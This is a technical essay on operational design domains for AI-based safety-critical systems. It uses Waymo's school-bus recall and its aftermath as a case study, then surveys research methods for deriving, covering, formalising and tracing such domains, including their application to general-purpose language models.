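The cause of a failure can remain uncertain even after the company has published an explanation and a repair, as happened with a series of incidents involving Waymo cars. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The car had come out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October.

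By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's lawyer, who wrote that one car drove past a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools knew of six cases. Waymo stressed that nobody had been injured.

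Waymo gave its diagnosis in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September Waymo widely deployed a release with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, the software could wrongly identify a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way.

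Of the six explanations, this is mainly mishandling downstream, because the filing describes cars that had already begun to yield to the bus. The older features also lacked an effective exception for a bus that was loading or unloading children, but this did no visible harm until the update changed the predictions. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was a learned component. Replaying the September recordings with the old and new methods would directly test the diagnosis, but the filing does not include this comparison.

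Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. The company decided on a repair on 30 October and installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over standing still for the bus. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

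The same release contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around stopped school buses. Releasing the changes together was sensible for safety, but it made diagnosis harder. If all the incidents had stopped, nobody outside the company could have known which change was responsible, much as with a retraining that has no control runs.

Early reports that the repair had failed were also hard to interpret. Austin's school district complained of five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. But the installation took until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old version. A district spokesman also reported a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*.

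### The records a regulator asked for

NHTSA's 3 December letter to Waymo contains a good practical list of what an investigator needs. For each incident, NHTSA requested the software version, the exact time and place, whether the car was inside its ODD, and whether any part of the system was degraded. It asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. Waymo also had to show the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, synchronised with the video. An investigator with these records could see whether the car had detected the bus, expected it to move, or planned to pass it anyway.

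In the letter, the agency also required Waymo to supply video of any involvement by remote assistants, who advise the cars from a distance, and to explain how it decided whether a car could proceed despite a stopped bus. The agency also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus. The answer may be as important as any video, because the agency could use it to calculate a rate.

A carmaker would struggle to get comparable records from a secretive supplier. NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

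### An incident after the repair

On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. The bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

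From the roadside, the January failure would have looked much like those in the autumn, with the car stopping for the bus and then driving on too soon, but the cause was different. In Waymo's account of the earlier incidents, the software wrongly concluded that the car was blocking another vehicle. In January, a person gave the wrong answer, and the software acted on it. The November 2025 repair may have worked as intended in this case and still made no difference.

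The incident also shows that a human check may not supply the missing correct answer. The car sent the assistant the right question, and a video of the bus would have answered it. A log that recorded only the assistant's "No" would have made the car's decision look reasonable. The NTSB can check that answer because the bus had cameras to record vehicles that passed it. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, and the public findings do not describe what the assistant could see.

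### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The public accounts do not explain why it covers fewer vehicles than the 3,067 in the original recall.

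According to Reuters, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, quotes the filing's wording as "a majority" and adds that the total counts are confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

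The repair could have worked even if most incidents came after it, depending on how long each period lasted. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. If the agency's count runs until the query opened, the later period is about 51 weeks, or roughly 36 when schools were in session. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 incidents before the repair was complete and 21 after. The rate would have fallen from 20/9 ≈ 2.2 a week to 21/36 ≈ 0.6 a week, a drop of almost three quarters. If the fleet was also growing, the drop per mile would be larger.

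But if the count stopped in mid-January 2026, the later period contains only about six school weeks, and the same 21 incidents would average 3.5 a week, more than before the repair. If a large majority of the incidents, such as nine in ten, fell in the later period, that would point to a higher weekly rate even over the full year. In either case, closer attention could have inflated the later count, since school districts and reporters now knew what to look for.

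Waymo's statement about citations has a similar weakness, because a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation and the months since March include the summer holidays. The statement is still some evidence of improvement, since schools reopened in August.

The incidents after the repair show that addressing the cause Waymo identified was not enough to stop the behaviour. The repair may not have fully removed that cause, there may have been other causes from the beginning, or a later software change may have introduced a new one. The January incident makes it most likely that there was more than one cause, though a single case cannot show what happened in the others.

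The later incidents do not prove that Waymo's original diagnosis was wrong. The older features and the new predictions could have caused every incident in September and October, and something else could have caused the later ones. To find out, NHTSA would have to check the records of each later incident to see whether the car's software again determined that the car was blocking another vehicle. To judge whether the repair helped, it would also need the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period. NHTSA has asked Waymo for both kinds of information, but the totals are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the two periods.

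## Methods for finding and narrowing the gaps

NHTSA began its school-bus inquiry only after cars had driven past stopped buses. Researchers have proposed several methods for finding gaps before anyone is in danger, or at least before the next incident. Ryan and McDermid propose examining the finished model, while most other methods start from recorded data, the written list of parameters or experience in service. Each method finds some kinds of gap and misses others, and parameters that nobody has listed or recorded are the hardest to find with any of them.

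### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Hand-written ranges often miss the relations between parameters. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* describes a way to derive the domain from records instead. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center treat each record as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. For the take-off component, a record would be a point on the chart of speed and altitude. Each point, called an anchor, counts as evidence for the conditions close to it.

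The local affinity measures how strong that evidence is. It equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a condition x and an anchor xᵢ, it is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

This function is the anchor's kernel, and the matrix Σᵢ sets how far it reaches in each dimension. With a single parameter, the formula reduces to exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance from the anchor and w is the kernel's width. A condition's local affinity is about 0.61 at one width from the anchor and about 0.01 at three widths.

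A program then combines the local affinities of all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

Suppose a condition has local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors and practically none to the rest. Its overall affinity is

1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Two fairly close records therefore count for more than either alone, but the total never exceeds 1. If the data held the second anchor twice, its contribution would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 without any new information. To prevent this, the program merges records that lie within the recording system's resolution before it places the kernels.

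The program also sets the kernel widths from the data, using the median distance from each anchor to its nearest neighbour. In dense areas a kernel can be up to √(ln N) times as wide as this median, or about 2.6 times for 1,000 anchors, which is enough to close the gaps between neighbours. Isolated anchors get much narrower kernels, so one stray record does not extend the domain far.

Next, the developers set a threshold, the lowest affinity that still counts as inside the domain. They hold back some of the records and decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. With 999 held-back records and a limit of 10 percent, the threshold is the 100th lowest affinity among those records. A future record then has at most a 10 percent chance of falling below the threshold, provided it comes from the same population as the held-back ones.

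Finally, the developers can supply points that must stay outside the domain. If the affinity at such a point exceeds a chosen limit, the program shrinks the kernel of the anchor that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every excluded point is below the limit. Suppose the condition with affinity 0.8 turns out to be unsafe and the limit is 0.3. If each step halves the chosen anchor's Σ, which squares that anchor's local affinity, four steps are enough.

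| Step | Local affinity to anchor 1 | Local affinity to anchor 2 | Overall affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Shrinking a kernel also lowers the affinity of valid conditions near the same anchor. In 72 trials on artificial domains, at most 5 percent of the valid points that had passed the threshold fell below it afterwards.

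### The collision-avoidance test

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The vertical version advises pilots to climb or descend, and the horizontal version advises them to turn left or right. Earlier research had defined an ODD for both, so the group could compare the derived domain with a known one, which most developers cannot do. For each system, they used a million test points, half from within and slightly beyond the known ranges and half from near recorded states.

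| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test points inside the known ODD | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Precision | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall at the calibrated threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

Precision is the share of accepted points that lie inside the known ODD, and recall is the share of points inside the known ODD that the method accepts. Accepting every point would have given precision scores of 0.789 and 0.738. The conditions the method accepted were almost always valid, but it rejected 41 percent of the valid conditions in the vertical test and 54 percent in the horizontal test.

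These rejections don't break the 10 percent budget, because the budget applies to conditions that resemble the records, and the test also sampled large parts of the known ODD that contain no recorded states. An aircraft that switched off its collision warnings in all those places would be less safe, so a developer would do better to use the rejections to decide where to collect more data.

The simplest alternative is a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses every record, but a hull cannot represent a hole. The group marked off a region in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They built the domain from records outside this region and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points inside it. The rate was 0.547 for the hull and 0.042 for the kernel method. The kernel method's rate fell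 to 0.0055 when the group also supplied points from the region as exclusions.

The group chose this region only for the experiment, since a real collision-avoidance system has to work when another aircraft is that close. The lowest figure also depends on taking the exclusions from the same region as the test points, whereas a developer can exclude only regions already known to be dangerous.

### Dense data and safe conditions

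The main limitation, as Christensen and colleagues explain, is that the derived domain shows where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes a dangerous condition if crews often flew in it without harm, and it leaves out a safe condition that nobody has flown in. They present the result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. They have not tested how well the method works when operation drifts away from the records or when records are mislabelled.

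The threshold needs to be chosen carefully when there are many parameters and few records. On an artificial domain with five parameters and 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86 percent of the points it should have rejected. Calibrated thresholds rejected at least 93.6 percent of such points in tests that included the same domain.

The method can reveal a relation that the experts missed, such as a combination of speed and altitude that never occurs. It can also show that a written range extends beyond the data. But it works only with recorded parameters, so it cannot separate light aircraft from heavy ones if nobody recorded take-off weight. The derived shape also does not show how common each condition is, because the program merges repeated records and keeps the counts separately.

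### Demonstrating coverage in many dimensions

A developer with a written ODD also has to show that the tests cover it, although the number of combinations soon exceeds what anyone can test. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose removing combinations that do not matter before counting the rest. Their method has five steps:

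1. Group parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the relation follows from physics or only from statistics.
3. Use these relations to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide the remaining ranges into bins, with finer bins where a parameter matters more for safety.
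5. Check that every remaining combination contains at least one test, and list those that do not.

They tried this on the vertical collision-avoidance system. Its five parameters gave 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced these to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the previous advice given to the pilot.

Physics then removed more. The group's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and they count a vertical distance of less than 100 feet as a near collision. With τ seconds left until the closest approach, only an aircraft within

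100 + 53.3 × τ feet

can still become a conflict. Ten seconds before the closest approach the limit is 633 feet, so the method drops every combination with a larger distance. The group also dropped encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. In the end 76,416 combinations remained.

The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6 percent. Before the constraints were applied, the same rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, so the constraints discard more than two thirds of the combinations the data covered. The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody designed these simulations to cover the ODD. The list of 74,415 empty combinations is useful because engineers can turn them into new tests.

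Removing combinations can itself create a gap. Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but this assumes that the other aircraft flies level. If it can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the two can approach each other twice as fast, and the limit at ten seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. The reduced list would then leave out a possible conflict with an aircraft 1,000 feet away. The group explains how to adjust the formula for this case but did not need to in its own scenarios. An engineer who reuses the method should therefore check the assumptions behind each cut as carefully as the final percentage.

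Full coverage would also show only that the tests had included each combination once, and the group says the model may still behave wrongly there. Their method handles parameters with a natural order, such as speed or brightness, but purely categorical parameters need separate treatment. The case study does not show that the method works in many dimensions, because it counted combinations of only three parameters and skipped the grouping step. Like any coverage count, the method cannot reveal a parameter that is missing from the list.

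### Adding probabilities to the domain

A coverage count ignores how often conditions occur, which the probabilistic model by Wiesbrock adds. A program can draw random test cases from the model in realistic proportions, and ordinary statistics then show how many are enough. His simplest formula is

n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂,

where n is the number of test cases, p̂ the measured failure rate and d the margin of error. The value of z depends on the required confidence and is 1.96 for 95 percent.

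If a supplier has to show that its detector fails at most once in 1,000 cases and expects about one failure in 2,000, it needs about 12,000 test cases for a margin of 0.0004. Wiesbrock also discusses a system that may miss a person on a railway track at most once in 100 million cases. With the same proportions, the supplier would need about 1.2 billion test cases. He recommends simulation because labelled pictures are expensive, but that many cases would be hard to run in a simulator too.

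Old test results need not go to waste. Suppose 800 of 1,000 test pictures show dry runways and 200 show wet ones, and the detector fails on 8 of the dry and 10 of the wet. The raw failure rate is 1.8 percent. If 40 percent of real landings are on wet runways, the rate in service should be closer to

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6 percent.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the wet-runway rate comes from only 200 pictures. Re-weighting also exposes missing tests. If the model includes icy runways but the test set has none, there is no icy-runway result to re-weight.

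Developers can compare the model with their training data in the same way. If 40 percent of runways are wet in the model but only 5 percent are in the training set, somebody made an assumption about the weather, perhaps without noticing. Developers need statistics from real operation to tell whether the model or the dataset is wrong.

An average can also hide a group of people for whom the system is dangerous. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector misses light-skinned people on the track in one case in 10 billion and dark-skinned people in one case in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets the limit. He would apply the limit to each group separately, but testers can do that only if skin colour is on the list. Even a careful statistical model therefore has the same omissions as the list it is based on.

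Wiesbrock, of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, published the method as a technical report. The report shows in detail how to build such a model for trains, which answers the objection that nobody could write one, but it does not compare the predicted failure rates with those of trains in service. If the stated frequencies are wrong, a large test will give a precise estimate for the wrong mixture of conditions.

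### Descriptions that a program can check

Both the coverage count and the probabilistic model are easier to use if a program can read the ODD. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote an ODD in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files, in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*. Their template, built from the ISO 34503 taxonomy, defines the available entries and their permitted values. In their example, the template caps the speed limit at 30. When they entered 31, the program did not produce the ODD and reported the rule that the value broke.

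The template has no default for the direction of travel, so anyone writing an ODD has to choose between left and right. Defaults are riskier because they let a writer overlook a choice. Lane width defaults to 2.7 metres, so a writer who never thinks about lanes still gets a valid file. The file at least records that assumption, unlike the assumptions that automotive engineers said they kept in their heads.

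Skoglund and colleagues judged that their approach fully met five of eight criteria and partly met the other three. Pkl has no built-in version history, so developers need another tool to record who changed a limit and why. The file also does not refer directly to the taxonomy, so somebody has to translate each term into Pkl, and a condition can lose its meaning in translation.

According to the concept paper for ASAM's *OpenODD*, which preceded the finished format, the list of attributes used to describe an operating domain can never be exhaustive because the world is open. But a description can be complete relative to that list if it places every attribute either inside or outside the domain. A program can check this kind of completeness, but not whether the list is missing an attribute.

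It also matters whether an ODD includes conditions it does not mention. A permissive ODD includes everything it does not exclude, while a restrictive one includes only what it names. If a developer wrote an ODD before electric scooters became common, a permissive format would include scooter riders by accident, and a restrictive one would leave them out. Skoglund and colleagues chose a restrictive format, which is safer as a specification, but the car must still recognize in traffic that a scooter rider is outside the ODD.

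### Tracing between the domain and the data

A machine-readable ODD also makes it easier to connect each condition with the data that represent it. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes doing this through scenarios. A scenario combines the vehicle's possible movements, the movements of others around it, and an environment, such as a city street with at least 500 lux of light. A program would assign recordings to the scenarios they show. Developers could then check whether every scenario has some data, whether it has enough, and whether the proportions are right.

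Tracing from the scenarios to the data reveals shortages, but tracing from the data back to the scenarios could be more valuable, because a recording that fits no scenario may show a condition missing from the ODD. Rabe's process also saves computing time by pruning the dataset to the recordings that the ODD requires. Like the strict check that would delete a blurred runway picture, this pruning could remove evidence of a gap in the ODD. Before pruning, developers could review a sample of the unmatched recordings to find out why each one does not fit.

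Constraints can also introduce errors into the scenario list. Rabe would rule out implausible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway. Uber's designers made a similar assumption about pedestrians and crosswalks. A more cautious developer might search the recordings for exceptions before removing a combination. Rabe's paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and he has not yet evaluated the process on the three public driving datasets he chose.

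Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace safety requirements through the layers of a system in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. Their example is a system that keeps a car in its lane on an American highway. The top requirement is that the car stays within a safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive that the error in the car's estimated sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive camera frames. In further steps, they derive requirements for the lane detector, such as finding more than 91 percent of the lane markings. Each detector requirement applies to a stated part of the ODD.

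A trail like this lets a reader question individual numbers. For example, the calculation gives a minimum accuracy of 0.973 if errors tend to persist from frame to frame, but the group settled on 0.889, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and validation results. The lower figure may be reasonable, depending on how well those safeguards work in the same conditions. If the ODD later changes, the trail also shows which requirements the engineers have to reconsider, though it cannot show that the ODD should have changed.

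### What rules and standards require

Aviation guidance comes closest to demanding proof of completeness. In its current concept paper, EASA asks applicants to define the parameters of the component's ODD, trace them to those of the whole system, and confirm that the ODD is appropriate. The paper also requires the test data to be complete but, as Stefani and colleagues point out, does not explain how to demonstrate this. In an earlier project, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace divided a domain into parts and checked that each part had enough examples. But they judged the result by eye and did not say how small the parts should be.

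Complete test data would not reveal a parameter missing from the ODD. The separate requirement for an appropriate ODD addresses such omissions, but it depends on the judgement of the applicant and the regulator. Christensen and colleagues say that their method cannot determine whether the ODD omits a parameter without independent information about what the ODD should contain.

This guidance is still changing. In 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the concept paper, which extends it to more kinds of AI and more advanced automation. EASA still called that issue "proposed" in a September conference paper (EASA, 2026). Binding rules will take longer. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate its general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation.

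For road vehicles, ISO 34503 sets out the taxonomy and form of an ODD. According to Skoglund and colleagues, it relies on natural language and provides no standard way to exchange an ODD between tools. The British specification PAS 1883, which ASAM cites, states that a list of attributes can never be exhaustive.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training data. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for a reasoned safety case from the developer. Both seem to leave it to the developer to argue that the ODD and the evidence for it are good enough. None of these documents appears to contain a test for whether an ODD is complete. If ASAM is right about the open world, no such test is possible, and a regulator can only ask how hard the developer looked for gaps and what happens when one is found later.

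### Restricting the domain after an incident

Searches for gaps usually find some, and the fastest response is to narrow the operating domain. Waymo did this within hours of losing a car to floodwater, long before it could finish new software. A restriction works only if the system can check for the restricted condition before it is in danger.

Developers can test a proposed restriction against their own records. Suppose a fleet has 40 recorded near misses, and a new rule about rain would have prevented 36 of them while cancelling 2 percent of all trips. The remaining four are worth examining, because they may have happened in dry weather on a road wet from a burst water main, or have nothing to do with water. A rule that fits all 40 events may still miss the next one, because developers can tailor it too closely to past cases.

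Trying to write a restriction can expose a missing parameter. After a heavy aircraft makes a dangerous take-off, the developers of the take-off component might try to exclude the conditions in which it happened. If the specification lists only speed and altitude, they would have to exclude Mach 0.20 near sea level, which would rule out nearly every ordinary take-off by lighter aircraft. When a restriction has to ban so much normal operation to prevent one kind of failure, the specification probably lacks the parameter that distinguishes the failures from normal operation, which in this example is weight.

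Restricting the domain also stops developers from gathering evidence in regular service under the excluded conditions, as when Waymo kept cars off the road during storms. They therefore need to test on a closed track, in simulation or with a safety driver before they widen the domain again.

### Expanding in stages

Many developers start with a small domain and add conditions as they gather evidence. If trips are independent and n trips pass without a failure, developers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30,000 trips without a failure, a company could claim with that confidence that the rate is below about one in 10,000.

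Suppose the company then adds night driving, which makes up 2 percent of its trips. After another 30,000 trips without a failure, it has only 600 night trips, enough to claim only that the night-time failure rate is below one in 200, even though the overall figure looks as good as before. The company has to count the evidence separately for each condition it adds. It would need 30,000 failure-free night trips to make the same claim about night driving as about day driving.

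Expanding in stages limits how many people a gap can harm before someone notices it. It works best for conditions that the company adds on purpose, such as night driving or a new city. But an unlisted condition can enter at any stage, and nobody will separately count the trips in which it occurs. A company can reduce this risk a little by keeping each step small and waiting long enough between steps for complaints and reports of near misses to arrive.

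### Returning field findings to the specification

Repairing only the model leaves the gap in the ODD, as in the low-sun case. In Shahbeigi and colleagues' scheme, any reproducible failure found during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and the developers must repeat the safety process. The same rule would make sense for failures in service, though a company with thousands of reports would need a way to decide which ones share a cause.

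The EASA aviation objectives that Christensen and colleagues quote require applicants to decide in advance which data to record in operation, and to set measures, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their design assumptions still hold. Machine-readable formats should then help with assessing changes to the ODD. ASAM wants engineers to be able to compare two versions of an ODD and see which test scenarios the change adds or removes.

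If a program adds every new field record to a derived domain as an anchor, even a near miss will make the domain larger. The developers therefore have to mark dangerous records as exclusions. In the take-off case, however, a safe take-off by a 50-tonne aircraft and a dangerous one by a 72-tonne aircraft, both at Mach 0.20 and the same altitude, would make the same point both an anchor and an exclusion.

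Christensen and colleagues' method requires the developers to resolve such conflicts before the program runs. If they delete one of the two records as an error, the gap will remain. If they investigate the conflict instead, they may find that both records are correct and that the two aircraft differed in something the component never measured. Such a contradiction is one of the few signs of a missing parameter that a program can find by itself, but it appears only after a take-off has gone wrong and somebody has recorded it as dangerous.

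## Operating domains for systems built on general-purpose AI models

The take-off component has only two inputs, so engineers can draw its domain on a chart. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, accepts almost any text, and its developer cannot know what people will ask it to do. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that systems built on such models need an ODD too. Trail of Bits, a computer-security company, published the paper in March 2023, and it reappeared as a preprint in June 2026.

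### Why a risk assessment needs a stated use

Safety engineers recognize that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt somebody, whereas AI researchers often call a system safe when it does what people intend. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner too sharply. Engineers can write this safety requirement only because they know the car will share the road with others.

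A risk assessment lists hazards and rates each by its severity and likelihood, both of which depend on how the system is used. A wrong number, for example, can do far more harm in a prescription than in a pub quiz. If nobody has stated what the model is for, assessors cannot limit the list of hazards or rate them meaningfully. Khlaaf concludes that the lack of an ODD has made the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate. Without one, developers and users also cannot tell under which conditions a model stops behaving as intended.

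She proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. The comparison also allows for some assessment of the model itself, since authorities certify engines separately from aircraft. But an engine's certificate includes operating limits, and a model's supplier could publish similar limits for the model.

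*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, points out that the developers of an older, narrow system had to decide what its task covered and where its data would come from before they could build it. An organisation can start building on a general-purpose model without doing either. Even so, according to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), any software has an operational design domain (ODD) that follows from its design, whether or not anyone has defined it.

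### The five categories of the proposed ODD

Khlaaf divides the ODD into five categories. The last column shows her entries for a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some groups of people.

| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or health | Human health |
| Users and agents | People who use, build, supervise or label data for the system, and people whose data it processes | End user |
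| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard can arise, such as data, source code or the interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Attributes such as age, disability, language and race | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose, such as data, money or staff | Data |

The triggering event is the use of the classifier on non-white skin, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, which means "critical" severity and "probable" occurrence. The B is a judgement, because she treats estimating likelihood as an open problem outside the paper's scope.

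The taxonomy works mainly as a checklist for finding hazards. A car's ODD lists conditions and their limits, whereas these categories include race, which should not determine whether the classifier switches itself off. The developers still have to write the limits.

It is a long checklist. Khlaaf wants assessors to go through every category and consider how the entries interact. Counting only the main entries, one application has 8 kinds of user or agent, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which gives

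8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384

combinations. A real team would have to skip most of them, and could skip a hazard in the process.

### Why text is harder to delimit than a road

Engineers can state a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour, but open-ended text has no agreed parameters. A program can count the words in a request or identify its language, but neither helps much in predicting whether the model will handle the request well. A few tasks have a natural measure, though few real requests do. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a task in which a language model reads about a coin being flipped and works out which side ends up on top. The number of flips sets the limit of the domain.

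It is unclear what counts as one use. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) shows that the same system can look general or specialised depending on whether one describes its use as "social media" or "next-token prediction". Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per use is ambiguous in the same way, because a use such as "human health" includes both appointment reminders and advice on drug doses.

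No sensor reports the context of use. A question about the maximum dose of a medicine may come from a hospital pharmacist or from a frightened parent whose child has swallowed some. Both may use the same words, but the safe answers differ, so a monitor that checks only the text has the same limitation as one that measures only the take-off component's speed and altitude.

The surrounding software can supply some of the missing context, such as the user's job or the time of day. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, includes an institution's rules in the ODD. Its example is a robot that could physically cross a crowded hospital corridor but may not do so at certain hours. The software can check that rule with a clock, but it is much harder to check whether a nurse has logged in and then handed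 the tablet to somebody else.

Users can also change the task, which with a chatbot takes only one typed sentence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that people use general-purpose systems for many tasks that nobody anticipated, which makes it hard to assure safety across all of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the supplier can also update the model, and that the company whose product depends on it does not control those updates.

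*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron and recommends simpler models for many safety-critical settings, which would avoid the need to define an operating domain for a general-purpose model there. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) instead proposes a structured assessment of the general-purpose system, although it describes the safe operating envelope as "far from intuitive". It also warns that an assessment may become invalid if its assumptions fail, and says that developers seldom document them. Documenting these assumptions would serve much of the purpose of an ODD.

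### Fixing the domain for one application

These objections apply most strongly to defining a domain for the model as a whole. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes defining out-of-distribution inputs as very difficult, "if not impossible", for a language model in general, but more feasible for a specific application. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* gives the example of a user entering a cake recipe into an assistant for fixing internet connections. The language model can process the recipe, but the recipe is outside the assistant's domain.

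Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to draft discharge letters that summarise each patient's stay. Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS hospital trust in London, has used such a tool since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The tool drafts the letter from the trust's own records, and a clinician reviews and finalises it, as described in NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice*. The operating domain in this table is invented.

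| Condition | How software checks it |
|---|---|
| The patient is an adult on one of 12 named wards | Date of birth and ward code |
| The stay lasted at most 30 days | Admission and discharge dates |
| The record has an admission note, test results and a medication list | Each field contains an entry |
| The model and its instructions are the versions that the hospital tested | Version numbers |
| The doctor discharging the patient approves the letter | Login and signature before release |

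If a condition fails, the doctor writes the letter by hand, which is a much easier fallback than stopping a car in a flood. The assistant can also have a button instead of a text box. The button sends the record to the model with fixed instructions, so users cannot easily give the model a different task.

A hospital can measure how well a language model writes discharge summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* did this at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians judged 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones the model had written. The model's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3 percent of the model's summaries and 95.5 percent of the physicians', and they rejected 3.1 percent of the model's. At that rate, a hospital with 300 discharges a week would get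 about nine unacceptable drafts, and it could test whether its doctors catch them. These figures apply to that tool in that hospital and are weak evidence of how the same model would perform elsewhere.

The invented domain still has a gap. A patient might arrive from another hospital, where doctors had started her on a blood thinner, without her earlier notes ever reaching the electronic record. The draft letter would then omit the drug even though every condition in the table holds. The reviewing doctor may not notice, because nothing in the draft looks wrong. Excluding transferred patients would help if staff record transfers reliably.

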